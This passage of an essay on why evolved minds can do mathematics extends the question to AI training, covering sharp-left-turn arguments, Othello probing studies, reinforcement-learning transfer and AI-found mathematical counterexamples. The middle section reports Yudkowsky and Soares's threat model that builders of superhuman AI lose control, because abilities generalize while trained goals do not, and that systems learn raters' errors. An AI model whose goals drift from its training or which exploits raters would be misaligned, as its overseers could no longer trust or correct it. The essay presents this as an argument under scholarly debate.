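Schechter assumes that accurate beliefs generally help an animal. The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues deny this for perception. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, imagine creatures that choose between territories containing different amounts of a resource such as water. Too little means thirst and too much means drowning, so a middling amount is best. A creature sees only a few colours, and several amounts can produce the same colour. They compare two strategies:

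- A "Truth" creature works out the most likely amount behind each colour and chooses the colour whose most likely amount has the best payoff.
- A "Fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the amounts that could lie behind each colour, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the best average.

Suppose red has a 40 per cent chance of meaning an amount worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance of meaning each of two other amounts worth 1. Blue always means an amount worth 6. The Truth creature values red at 10 and chooses it, but gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 on average. The Fitness-only creature chooses blue and gets 6. Prakash and colleagues prove that this advantage is general, and that selection against accurate perception grows stronger as the world or the senses become more complex.

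The example also shows a weakness in the comparison. To arrive at 4.6, the Fitness-only creature needs the correct probability of each amount of water, so it uses more accurate information about the world than the Truth creature, which keeps only its best guess.

Hoffman's group also argues that evolution would shape the senses to show payoffs and hide the reality behind them, as icons on a computer screen hide what happens inside the machine. A creature might see the same colour for too little water and for too much, because both are equally bad.

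| Amount of water | Colour that shows the amount | Colour that shows the payoff | What the creature should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | Red | Red | Look for more |
| Enough | Yellow | Green | Stay |
| Too much | Blue | Red | Get away |

A creature that perceives only payoffs can tell that something is wrong, but not whether to look for water or escape from it. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, credits this objection to Anderson (2015) and reports that Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated creatures that used the same senses for many tasks and found that those with accurate perception did best. Dalla Riva proves more generally that if an animal's senses cannot change from one task to the next, selection preserves the distinctions its tasks require. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add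 that in a changing environment even seemingly useless information can raise fitness.

Other critics question what "accurate" means here. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen holds that one must specify what a perception represents before asking whether it is true. *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019) gives Hoffman's response to Cohen.

None of this gives much reason to doubt mathematics. Hoffman has said that his theorem is about perception, and that selection would favour some skill with numbers because two bites of an apple are worth more than one. Anyone who used the theorem to reject mathematics would also have to reject the theorem, because it is mathematical. Dalla Riva expects selection to favour accuracy about distinctions that matter in many tasks, and number is one of them.

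### What each reply to Wallace implies

If mathematics is a by-product, it is reliable only if the ability it came from was reliable and stayed reliable when extended to new subjects. Street raises the same issue about whether a sense of moral truth might be a by-product of some other capacity. If that capacity had nothing to do with moral truth, the moral sense would be an extraordinary fluke, like an eye arising as a by-product of something unrelated to seeing. If the capacity already involved some grasp of moral truth, that grasp needs an explanation too. She accepts that astrophysics is a by-product, since it refines older abilities to discover physical features of the world.

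Mathematics is closer to astrophysics than to morality in this respect. It most plausibly developed from reasoning about things, which hunters tested whenever they went where they expected an animal to be. These tests missed some errors, as the /Gwi trackers' mistake about ants and termites shows.

A principle that is reliable for everyday things can also fail when people extend it to everything. Foragers sort things by descriptions such as "animals with rounded hooves", and it seems obvious that every description picks out a collection of things. The German logician Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on a principle of this kind. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that it leads to a contradiction when applied to the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. If that collection is a member of itself, then by its own description it is not, and if it is not, then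 it is.

Schechter says that rivalry or mate choice could also have produced reliable reasoning, for instance if clear thinking showed potential partners that someone was healthy. Like any courtship display, clear thinking would work this way only if potential partners could judge it.

If selection favoured winning arguments, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies, people should be biased when they make their own case, because a speaker gains by being convincing. They should be more careful when they judge someone else's case, because a listener who believes a false accusation may lose an ally. Nautilus' *The Problem with the Way Scientists Study Reason* compares reason to a cherry pitter, which seems badly designed to anyone who uses it as a hammer. Solitary thinking may likewise be the wrong use for an ability that works best in argument, which would explain why groups solve logic puzzles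 that most people fail alone. On this account, people reach the truth by looking for errors in each other's arguments, provided that the listeners can follow them.

### Wigner and physics

Physics offers the strongest evidence that mathematical reasoning stays reliable far from its origins. Eugene Wigner's 1960 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* notes that Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4 per cent, yet it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Physicists first used the matrix form of quantum mechanics on simple problems such as the hydrogen atom. When they applied it to helium, where the original rules for calculating did not work, it gave the lowest energy level correctly to about one part in ten million. Wigner found it "hard to believe" that natural selection had brought human reasoning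 to such perfection.

Part of the effect comes from how people choose their mathematics and their problems. Newton developed his calculus partly to describe motion, and physicists concentrate on problems they can treat mathematically. But these choices cannot explain why the equations for helium gave an answer that nobody had put into them, or why the ellipse, which the Greeks had studied, turned out to fit the orbit of Mars about 1,800 years later.

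Wigner's examples are good evidence that mathematicians reason correctly. They are weaker evidence about mathematical objects, because if Field is right, a useful theory need not be true. They also cover only the small part of mathematics that physicists use. And as Clarke-Doane points out, evidence that beliefs are true does not explain how people came to have true beliefs. Someone who checked the reports about the Nepalese village and found them all correct would have more reason to believe the next one, but would still not know where the information came from.

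### Proof, checking and correction

A proof breaks a difficult conclusion into steps that are each easy to judge, so selection only had to make people reliable at judging small steps. But someone who makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred has only a 37 per cent chance of getting a 100-step proof entirely right (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If each person who checks the proof finds nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, the chance that it is free of mistakes rises to 90 per cent after one check, 99 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. By checking each other's work, a group of fallible people can therefore be far more reliable than any of its members.

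The calculation assumes that different checkers miss different mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. If everyone had inherited the same blind spot, no amount of checking would have found the flaw, which is Street's objection about contaminated tools.

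Mathematicians have several ways to reduce this risk. They can reach a result by two different methods, count objects, or have a computer check every step. A computer doesn't share our ancestry, although people choose its rules. Mathematicians can also recognise a contradiction, as Frege did when Russell wrote to him. Moral arguments have no equally clear signal of failure. Mathematicians normally reach the kind of agreement that Graham thought impossible for intuitions, and it usually survives when people from different countries and centuries check the work.

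Checking a proof can show that its conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. For example, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove that some infinite collection is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. No survival advantage ever depended on the answer, and mathematicians don't agree on how to settle it.

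Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, combines realism about mathematics with the view that, except in arithmetic, many different versions of it are equally real. If that is right, the infinite collection exists in some versions and not in others, and mathematicians describe something real whichever answer they adopt. Their reliability on such questions is then unsurprising, since it is hard for a consistent theory to be wrong.

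This does not help with the whole numbers, where Clarke-Doane thinks there is only one correct version. One of the axioms of arithmetic is that every whole number has another after it. Experience with pebbles suggests this but cannot establish it, because any supply of pebbles is finite. Mathematicians have reasoned from the axiom for more than two thousand years without finding a contradiction. That is good evidence that it is consistent with the other axioms, but not that an endless series of numbers exists.

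## What each reply implies about optimizers in general

Wallace saw that people can do far more than their ancestors' lives required, and concluded that natural selection had not made their minds. Some AI researchers make the same observation but accept that selection was the cause. They conclude that a process that rewards one limited thing can produce abilities far beyond it, and that training neural networks may do the same.

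An optimizer is a process that searches for things that score well on some measure. Natural selection is one, with surviving offspring as the measure. Another is gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. A network turns an input into an output through calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step, gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the network's score on a batch of examples, then moves all the parameters a little in the better direction. The score is called the training objective, and a language model's is at first based on predicting the next word in texts that people have written. Like selection, gradient descent makes changes based on their immediate effect, never on their later usefulness.

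### From foragers to the Moon

The best-known advocates of the argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who runs it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

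Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some team will eventually build a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it will probably not need training for its most skilled feats, just as humanity reached the Moon without generations of "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". He calls the moment when a system's abilities leap beyond its training a "sharp left turn". The argument runs as follows:

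1. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, and human ancestors left them by foraging.
2. The minds that resulted could learn mathematics and build rockets.
3. Training a neural network is also a blind search for whatever scores well.
4. A network trained on a limited objective may therefore acquire abilities far outside it.

Yudkowsky also offers a reason to expect this. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that MIRI published in June 2022, he claims that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that a search that has to handle many problems will find this core instead of many unrelated solutions. His analogy is a system that has learned the common core of arithmetic. Trainers might get it to answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case, but the exception would probably break down on problems unlike those in training. Soares likewise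 holds that very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, which draws a system towards general competence.

The word "limited" creates a difficulty for the argument, because a simple score can require a wide range of abilities. Fitness is a single number, but raising it in the Kalahari took tracking, language and a knowledge of plants. Predicting the next word also sounds narrow, but a system can reliably continue the text "4,768 + 3,589 =" only if it can work out the answer, 8,357. A wide range of abilities is therefore not in itself evidence of transfer, meaning improvement at a task that nobody selected or trained for. Foragers do seem to provide a real case of transfer, since their lives did not require algebra or proof.

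Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that abilities spread to new domains while goals do not. People went from tracking antelope to landing on the Moon, but they did not come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that merely happened to go with a high score during training. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disagrees about goals because, by his measure, humans have been more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. Wallace's problem supports only the claim about abilities. A child who learns calculus is evidence that a mind can do things it was not selected for, and would be equally good evidence if people did want as many descendants as possible.

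### Pope and the role of culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human history does not support that forecast about AI. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope notes that in most species, almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes reach the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn. He assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, that is more than 100,000 adjustments for each step of selection. So when people began to accumulate knowledge, their abilities grew enormously with very little change in their brains.

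On Pope's account, this could happen only because evolution had been wasting almost everything that animals learned. AI developers do not have this waste. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas each animal's brain starts from scratch and what it learns is lost when it dies. Researchers have tried nested searches in which one learning process shapes another. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process, and later work got about the same performance with almost all of the inner process removed.

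Pope compares evolution to a car company whose vehicles explode because "insane space clowns" fitted land mines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing from its accidents. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) makes the related point that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice.

Pope also regards people in the ancestral and modern environments as separate training runs of the same system. On this view, a child who learns calculus at school is a new learner with new data, and her ability does not go beyond her training. He therefore expects no sudden gain in generality without a matching extension of the training data.

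This explains well why mathematics came so late and then grew so fast, but not why a forager's brain could absorb it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes or taught them signs and the numerals up to nine, but no chimpanzee has learned algebra. Selection among foragers produced something in the human brain that lets it benefit from teaching. Pope accepts that ancestral brains improved as they grew larger or more efficient. So the method of learning still transferred to mathematics.

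Neural networks offer a close parallel. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design they had developed mainly for translation. Others have since trained transformers on images, protein sequences and chess games. The designers had not chosen the transformer for those uses, just as natural selection had not favored the forager's brain for its ability to do calculus.

Mathematics is also a difficult case for Pope's claim about data. Someone who notices that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square can prove it without any new observations. Anyone who can tell a sound step from an unsound one can keep producing results and discarding the bad ones. An AI system with the same ability could extend what it can do without anyone supplying new data. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out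 their own data, but he expects them to need new experiments before they can go far in a new field, which is plausible for biology but much less so for mathematics.

Soares had already mentioned in 2022 that people answer him by appealing to culture, and he declined to argue the point further.

Some critics prefer to compare training to animal breeding, which was Wallace's model for a guiding intelligence. Breeders choose which animals to mate, watch the results and can change their standard the next year, much as engineers choose the training examples and adjust the score. But this comparison doesn't rule out unplanned results, because breeding also changes traits that breeders didn't select for. Guppies bred for larger brains, for example, also had smaller guts.

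### A prediction from each reply

Each reply to Wallace gives a different reason why human minds came to exceed what our ancestors needed. If human evolution is any guide to other optimizers, each reply therefore predicts something different about a trained system.

If foragers needed powerful reasoning, then optimizers produce the abilities that training requires. A system will learn to make long chains of inference if its tasks require them, but not if its tasks are easy. Some ability may transfer, as when a person who can reason about a missing mouse goes on to reason about pebbles, but it will not transfer far. Engineers who want a new ability should then add tasks that require it, which is close to what Pope expects. The prediction is hard to test on language models, because nobody has a complete list of the abilities needed to predict trillions of words of text.

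If mathematics is a by-product, an optimizer can produce abilities that extend well beyond its training tasks when one general procedure takes fewer resources than many special ones. Suppose training requires a system to add any two numbers up to 1,000. A system with room for 10,000 entries cannot store the table of a million sums. If training succeeds, the system must have something like the carrying rule, and it will probably add much larger numbers too. A system with room for ten million entries can pass every test up to 1,000 by memorizing the table and then fail on 4,768 + 3,589. A shortage of examples can also favour the rule, because each entry in the table has to be learned separately.

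Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give a reason to expect less of this in neural networks than in people. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and that much of it is repetitive. Selection had to encode everything it built into the brain in that small genome, so it favoured simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, which adjusts every parameter directly.

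One of their examples is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. At two bytes each, its 405 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. The supplement's "wild guess" is that this model is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structure. The supplement adds that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

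The genome's size limits what selection can specify in advance, but a person can learn much more, because the brain has something like 100 trillion connections in which to store experience. A small genome therefore favours a general learner over a long list of instincts, which fits the by-product reply well. Whether storage limits a learner also depends on how much it has to store. Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 37 for every parameter. That is far too many to memorise word for word, so gradient descent still favoured general rules.

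A general procedure may also need more steps than a system can take in one pass. The supplement estimates that Llama performs about 500 operations in sequence to produce each token, since it has 126 layers with about four operations in each. It can carry out longer procedures by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, as people do with pencil and paper for long sums.

If human intellect evolved because mates favoured it, then reasoning that applies widely depends on an unusual pressure. Runaway sexual selection requires mates who choose by displays, and most species never developed a preference for clever displays. The supplement points out that current AI systems, unlike human ancestors, do not have to win mates. The nearest equivalent is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and gradient descent favours the kinds they prefer. Raters, like mates, can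 reward only what they can judge. Yudkowsky warns that raters make systematic errors and that a system trained on their judgements will learn those errors too. On this account, training would improve fluency and charm first, and would improve reasoning only as far as raters could check it. However, engineers, unlike natural selection, can apply an unusual pressure whenever they choose.

If rivalry kept raising the standard of human reasoning, then an optimizer needs open-ended competition to produce such reasoning. In 2017 DeepMind trained a program called AlphaZero by having it play against itself, starting from only the rules of the game, and it beat the strongest existing chess program. Competition made it better at chess, but the version trained on chess could do nothing else. To produce broader abilities, the contests themselves must vary, as human disputes do when they turn from meat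 to loyalty to who is telling the truth. Even varied contests might not favour deep reasoning, since the tactics in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation became simpler as brains grew.

| Reply to Wallace | Prediction for a trained system | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers needed powerful reasoning | Ability follows the demands of training | Strong ability at something that no training task demanded |
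| Mathematics is a by-product | Reach is wide once a general procedure is cheaper than many special ones | Varied tasks and little storage, but no transfer |
| Mates favoured intellect | Wide reach is rare and needs an unusual pressure, such as judges who reward displays of intellect | Wide reach after training without such a pressure |
| Rivalry raised the standard | Ability keeps rising under open-ended competition and levels off without it | Ability that keeps rising on a fixed set of tasks |

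More than one of these predictions can be true, because they answer different questions. The hunting, courtship and rivalry replies explain why ability would rise, while the by-product reply explains how it could extend to subjects nobody had faced. In their most plausible forms, the first three also treat proof and algebra as by-products. Whether a network's abilities extend to new domains may therefore depend mostly on whether it has learned general procedures. The training pressure matters mainly because it must be strong and varied enough to make such procedures worthwhile.

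### Why one success proves little

All these predictions rest on human evolution, which Yudkowsky calls "our one data point" for a search that produced general intelligence. That data point is not a fair sample, because only a species that evolved general intelligence can ask how it evolved.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed this objection in 2012. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* examines the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. They replied that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves, because planets where it never evolved have no observers.

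Suppose that a billion planets have animals. If mathematicians evolve on one in ten of these planets, 100 million planets have them. If they evolve on one in a million, only a thousand do. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely mathematicians are to evolve lives on a planet where they did, so we can't work out the odds from our own case alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether this removes the evidence entirely. Some hold that a person's own existence favours theories on which more observers exist. In the example, the easier case has 100,000 times as many planets with mathematicians, so by this rule a person should think it far more likely. Others reject the rule because it would favour any theory that predicts enough observers, whatever the other evidence for it.

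Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that does not depend on this dispute, including abilities that evolved separately in other animals. The octopus line, for example, separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and humans would presumably be here whether or not octopuses could solve problems. Octopus intelligence is therefore fairer evidence that selection often produces problem-solving. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument still largely holds.

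Even so, opening jars takes far less abstract reasoning than mathematics. Elephants, dolphins, parrots and apes all have large brains for their kind, and most live in complex societies, yet none of them does algebra. Selection has acted on animals for more than half a billion years, and as far as anyone knows only the human line developed mathematics. This counts against the idea that a strong optimizer usually produces minds with very broad abilities.

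The absence of other mathematicians, however, is weaker evidence than it seems that mathematical ability is hard to evolve. The first species on a planet to do mathematics will always find no other, even if a second would have followed in ten million years. But if the ability evolved easily, some earlier species might well have had it. Cannell points out that we could have found many archaeological traces of other species that had reached human-like technology, but we have found none.

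Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution depended heavily on circumstances. Their supplement holds that running it again from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results, though that passage is about values such as friendship. They expect abilities to converge, because every mind has to predict the same world. But wolves and dolphins have been predicting that world for millions of years without sliding into Soares's well. Human success shows that the well exists, but it tells us very little about how close an ordinary search comes to its edge.

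A similar bias affects how people judge the breadth of their own abilities, because they can list the subjects they have learned but not the subjects no human mind can grasp. Some AI researchers go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. If they are right, mathematics would still be a surprising extension of a forager's mind, but it would be a poor measure of how far an optimizer's products can reach.

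Mathematics is rare among animals, but wide reach need not be equally rare in AI. Engineers choose the training data, much of it written by mathematicians, and they can change a design and try again within months. They can also train many networks and compare those that acquire an unexpected ability with those that do not, whereas biologists have only one case of mathematics in nature to study.

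## Trained neural networks and abilities their training did not ask for

Companies usually train a language model in stages, each with its own score. In the first, called pretraining, the model reads human-written text and, at every point, gives each possible next word a probability. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that follows. If a passage reads "the kudu ran into the trees" and the model gave "trees" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.5, it would be about 0.7. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these penalties over trillions of words.

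A later stage, reinforcement learning, often uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks the final answer of each attempt.
3. Gradient descent makes the wording of successful attempts more probable and the wording of failed ones less probable.

Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. But if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns almost nothing from it, because there is no success to reinforce.

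People who say that a model has gone beyond its training can mean quite different things:

- An unscored ability is one that training never measured but that helped to raise the score. A hunter's memory for waterholes is a human equivalent, since natural selection counts only offspring.
- An ability in an unseen domain concerns a subject that was absent from the training. The child of foragers who learns calculus has an ability of this kind.
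- A new result is something nobody knew before. It may lie in a subject that the system studied heavily.

Wallace's problem arises only when an ability appears in an unseen domain. Selection routinely produces abilities it did not score, and a mathematician can prove a new theorem after studying the field for twenty years, so neither of these raises the problem.

### A board inside the network

The best-studied ability that training did not score involves Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, so someone who has only a list of the moves has to work out each disc's current colour.

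Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such lists. The model never saw a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, nearly all its predicted moves were legal. It might have done this by picking up superficial patterns in the lists, or by keeping track of the board.

To find out, the researchers used a method called probing. They played through a game, recorded the numbers inside the network after each move, and trained a much smaller network to predict from those numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The small network got about 2 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when it worked from an Othello network that had received no training, so the information came from what the first network had learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language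 Models* (2025) compares the result to finding two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the current position in your game.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe's output for a disc changed to the other colour. In many cases the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence than the probe alone that the network uses this information.

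The 2022 probes worked well only if they were complicated enough to do some calculation of their own, which left doubt about how much the network itself had worked out. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simpler probes had worked poorly because the network records discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A very simple probe can read the board once researchers look for that distinction. The network's scheme is also simpler, because one rule for legal moves serves both players. Nanda and colleagues could control the network's moves by adding or subtracting a set of numbers.

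Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models of different designs. All seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99 per cent, and represented it in similar ways, so the finding is not specific to one network.

A network can predict well without having an accurate picture of what it is predicting. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on the turns taken by taxis in New York. It produced valid routes nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, only about two-thirds of its routes were valid. The network had learned only enough to do well on ordinary journeys, which is roughly the kind of limited result Wallace expected from selection.

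The Othello network was not explicitly trained to track the board, but tracking it is an excellent way to do the task it was trained on. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so training favoured a general procedure, as it would favour the carrying rule in addition over a long table of sums. The network's ability is still limited to Othello.

### From simple games to mathematics

Testing transfer to another subject needs a different kind of experiment, in which researchers train a model on one thing and test it on something else. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a language model played three games against itself: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Reinforcement learning rewarded the winning side.

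Kuhn poker shows why practice at games might help with mathematics. Each player puts one coin in the pot and receives one card. Suppose a player holds the queen and her opponent bets another coin, which brings the pot to three. She must pay one coin to see her opponent's card. If *p* is the chance that it is the jack rather than the king, she wins three coins with chance *p* and loses one with chance 1 − *p*. On average she gains 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 coins, so she should pay if *p* is more than 1/4. This calculation is elementary probability theory, which is not part of the game's rules.

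After this training, the model did better on tests of reasoning, by up to 10.5 per cent, although the games contained no mathematics problems. On all eight tests, it also did better than a model trained on examples of expert play. The researchers then looked for particular habits of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems.

| Habit of reasoning | Share of game records | Share of mathematics solutions |
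|---|---|---|
| Going through the cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |
| Calculating an expected value | 78% | 28% |

The model used expected value less often in mathematics because few of the problems required it. The other two habits are useful almost anywhere, and the model used them about as much in mathematics as in games, or more.

This is real transfer, though the gain is modest. It gives some support to the reply that rivalry raised the standard of human reasoning, since simple contests improved the model's general habits. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so the games may only have made it more careful in using what it had learned.

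### Whether training adds ability or draws it out

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised the same doubt about reinforcement learning on mathematics itself. They compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

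An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the model solves the easier problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the harder one in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the easier problem in 90 per cent of attempts and the harder one in none. The table gives the average number of problems solved at least once.

| | One attempt at each problem | 100 attempts at each problem |
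|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 1.87 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on, and that the original models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Six reinforcement learning methods produced similar results. But training a model to copy solutions from another model that reasoned differently added new reasoning patterns. Yue and colleagues concluded that the ability to reason comes from pretraining and that reinforcement learning draws it out.

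Others have disputed this. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, usually easier problems before harder ones, can also take a model beyond its starting point. The order plausibly matters because a model cannot learn from a problem it always fails. Practice on easier versions may lead to an occasional success on the hard problem, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

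The distinction between adding an ability and drawing one out is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct choices in a row, and the original model makes each one correctly half the time. It would produce the proof about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 99 per cent, it succeeds in more than a third of its attempts. Training could be described as only drawing out an ability the model already had. Teaching algebra to a forager's child could be described in the same way, but that description would not tell us whether foragers could solve equations.

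*OMEGA* (2025), a set of test problems, was an attempt to measure how far a trained skill extends. It distinguishes harder versions of a familiar problem, problems that combine two familiar methods, and problems that require abandoning the familiar method. One training problem is to find how many different five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. A solver can list the possible combinations of letters and count the arrangements of each, which gives 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 130. Some test problems look similar but require the solver to reason in reverse.

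The researchers trained models on the practice problems, and the models clearly improved on harder problems of the same kind. They improved only slightly on problems that combined methods, and little or not at all on problems that required them to abandon the method they had practised. Similarly, a hunter who has learned to track kudu would find it easier to track a larger herd than a different animal. But the models in that study date from 2025, and by the following summer stronger ones were answering questions that every mathematician who tried them had failed to answer.

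### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours at distance one. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps to the right and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point then has 12 such neighbours. Choosing the spacing well makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

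On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangement gives at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The number of pairs eventually outgrows that of any square grid, but only for enormous numbers of points, since *n*<sup>0.014</sup> is still only about 5 when *n* is 10<sup>50</sup>.

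The model replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, which have more symmetries. It then showed that suitable systems exist, using theorems that specialists in that field already knew. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician".

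People chose the problem, one of a collection of Erdős's questions that OpenAI gave the model, and checked the answer. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and made it somewhat more general. The model did the search on its own, and it succeeded about half the time when OpenAI allowed it the most computing, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The newsletter also reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

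Once they knew from this result that such constructions could work, Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine describes.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are expressions built from multiplication and addition. A rule can be reversible close up, meaning that nearby points never land on the same spot, but not reversible overall. For example, a runner on a circular track is in a different place after each step but returns to the start after a lap. The conjecture held that a polynomial rule on ordinary space is reversible overall if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the rule stretches volumes, is the same non-zero number everywhere.

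In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its rule has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Readers can check part of this by hand. The rule's third coordinate is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. This is 0 at (0, 0, −1/4), 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at (1, −3/2, 13/2), and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 at (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The other two coordinates also agree at all three points.

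In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains why a brute-force search was unlikely to find the counterexample. For a rule of this degree, 1,329 terms of the determinant have to cancel, and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also explains where the three points come from. If three different factors *A*, *B* and *C* multiply to give a cubic, one can split the product into a single factor and a pair in three ways, as *A* × *BC*, *B* × *AC* or *C* × *AB*. The rule is a disguised version of this multiplication, so three starting points give the same product. One step of the construction still looked like a miracle to Tao, who had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

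Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the result with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one can see the example is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Human mathematicians supplied much of that explanation within days. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

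### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula based on logarithms predicts 78,627 primes below one million, and there are 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that the error never gets much larger than the square root of the number, which here is 1,000. It is usually stated as the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on a single line.

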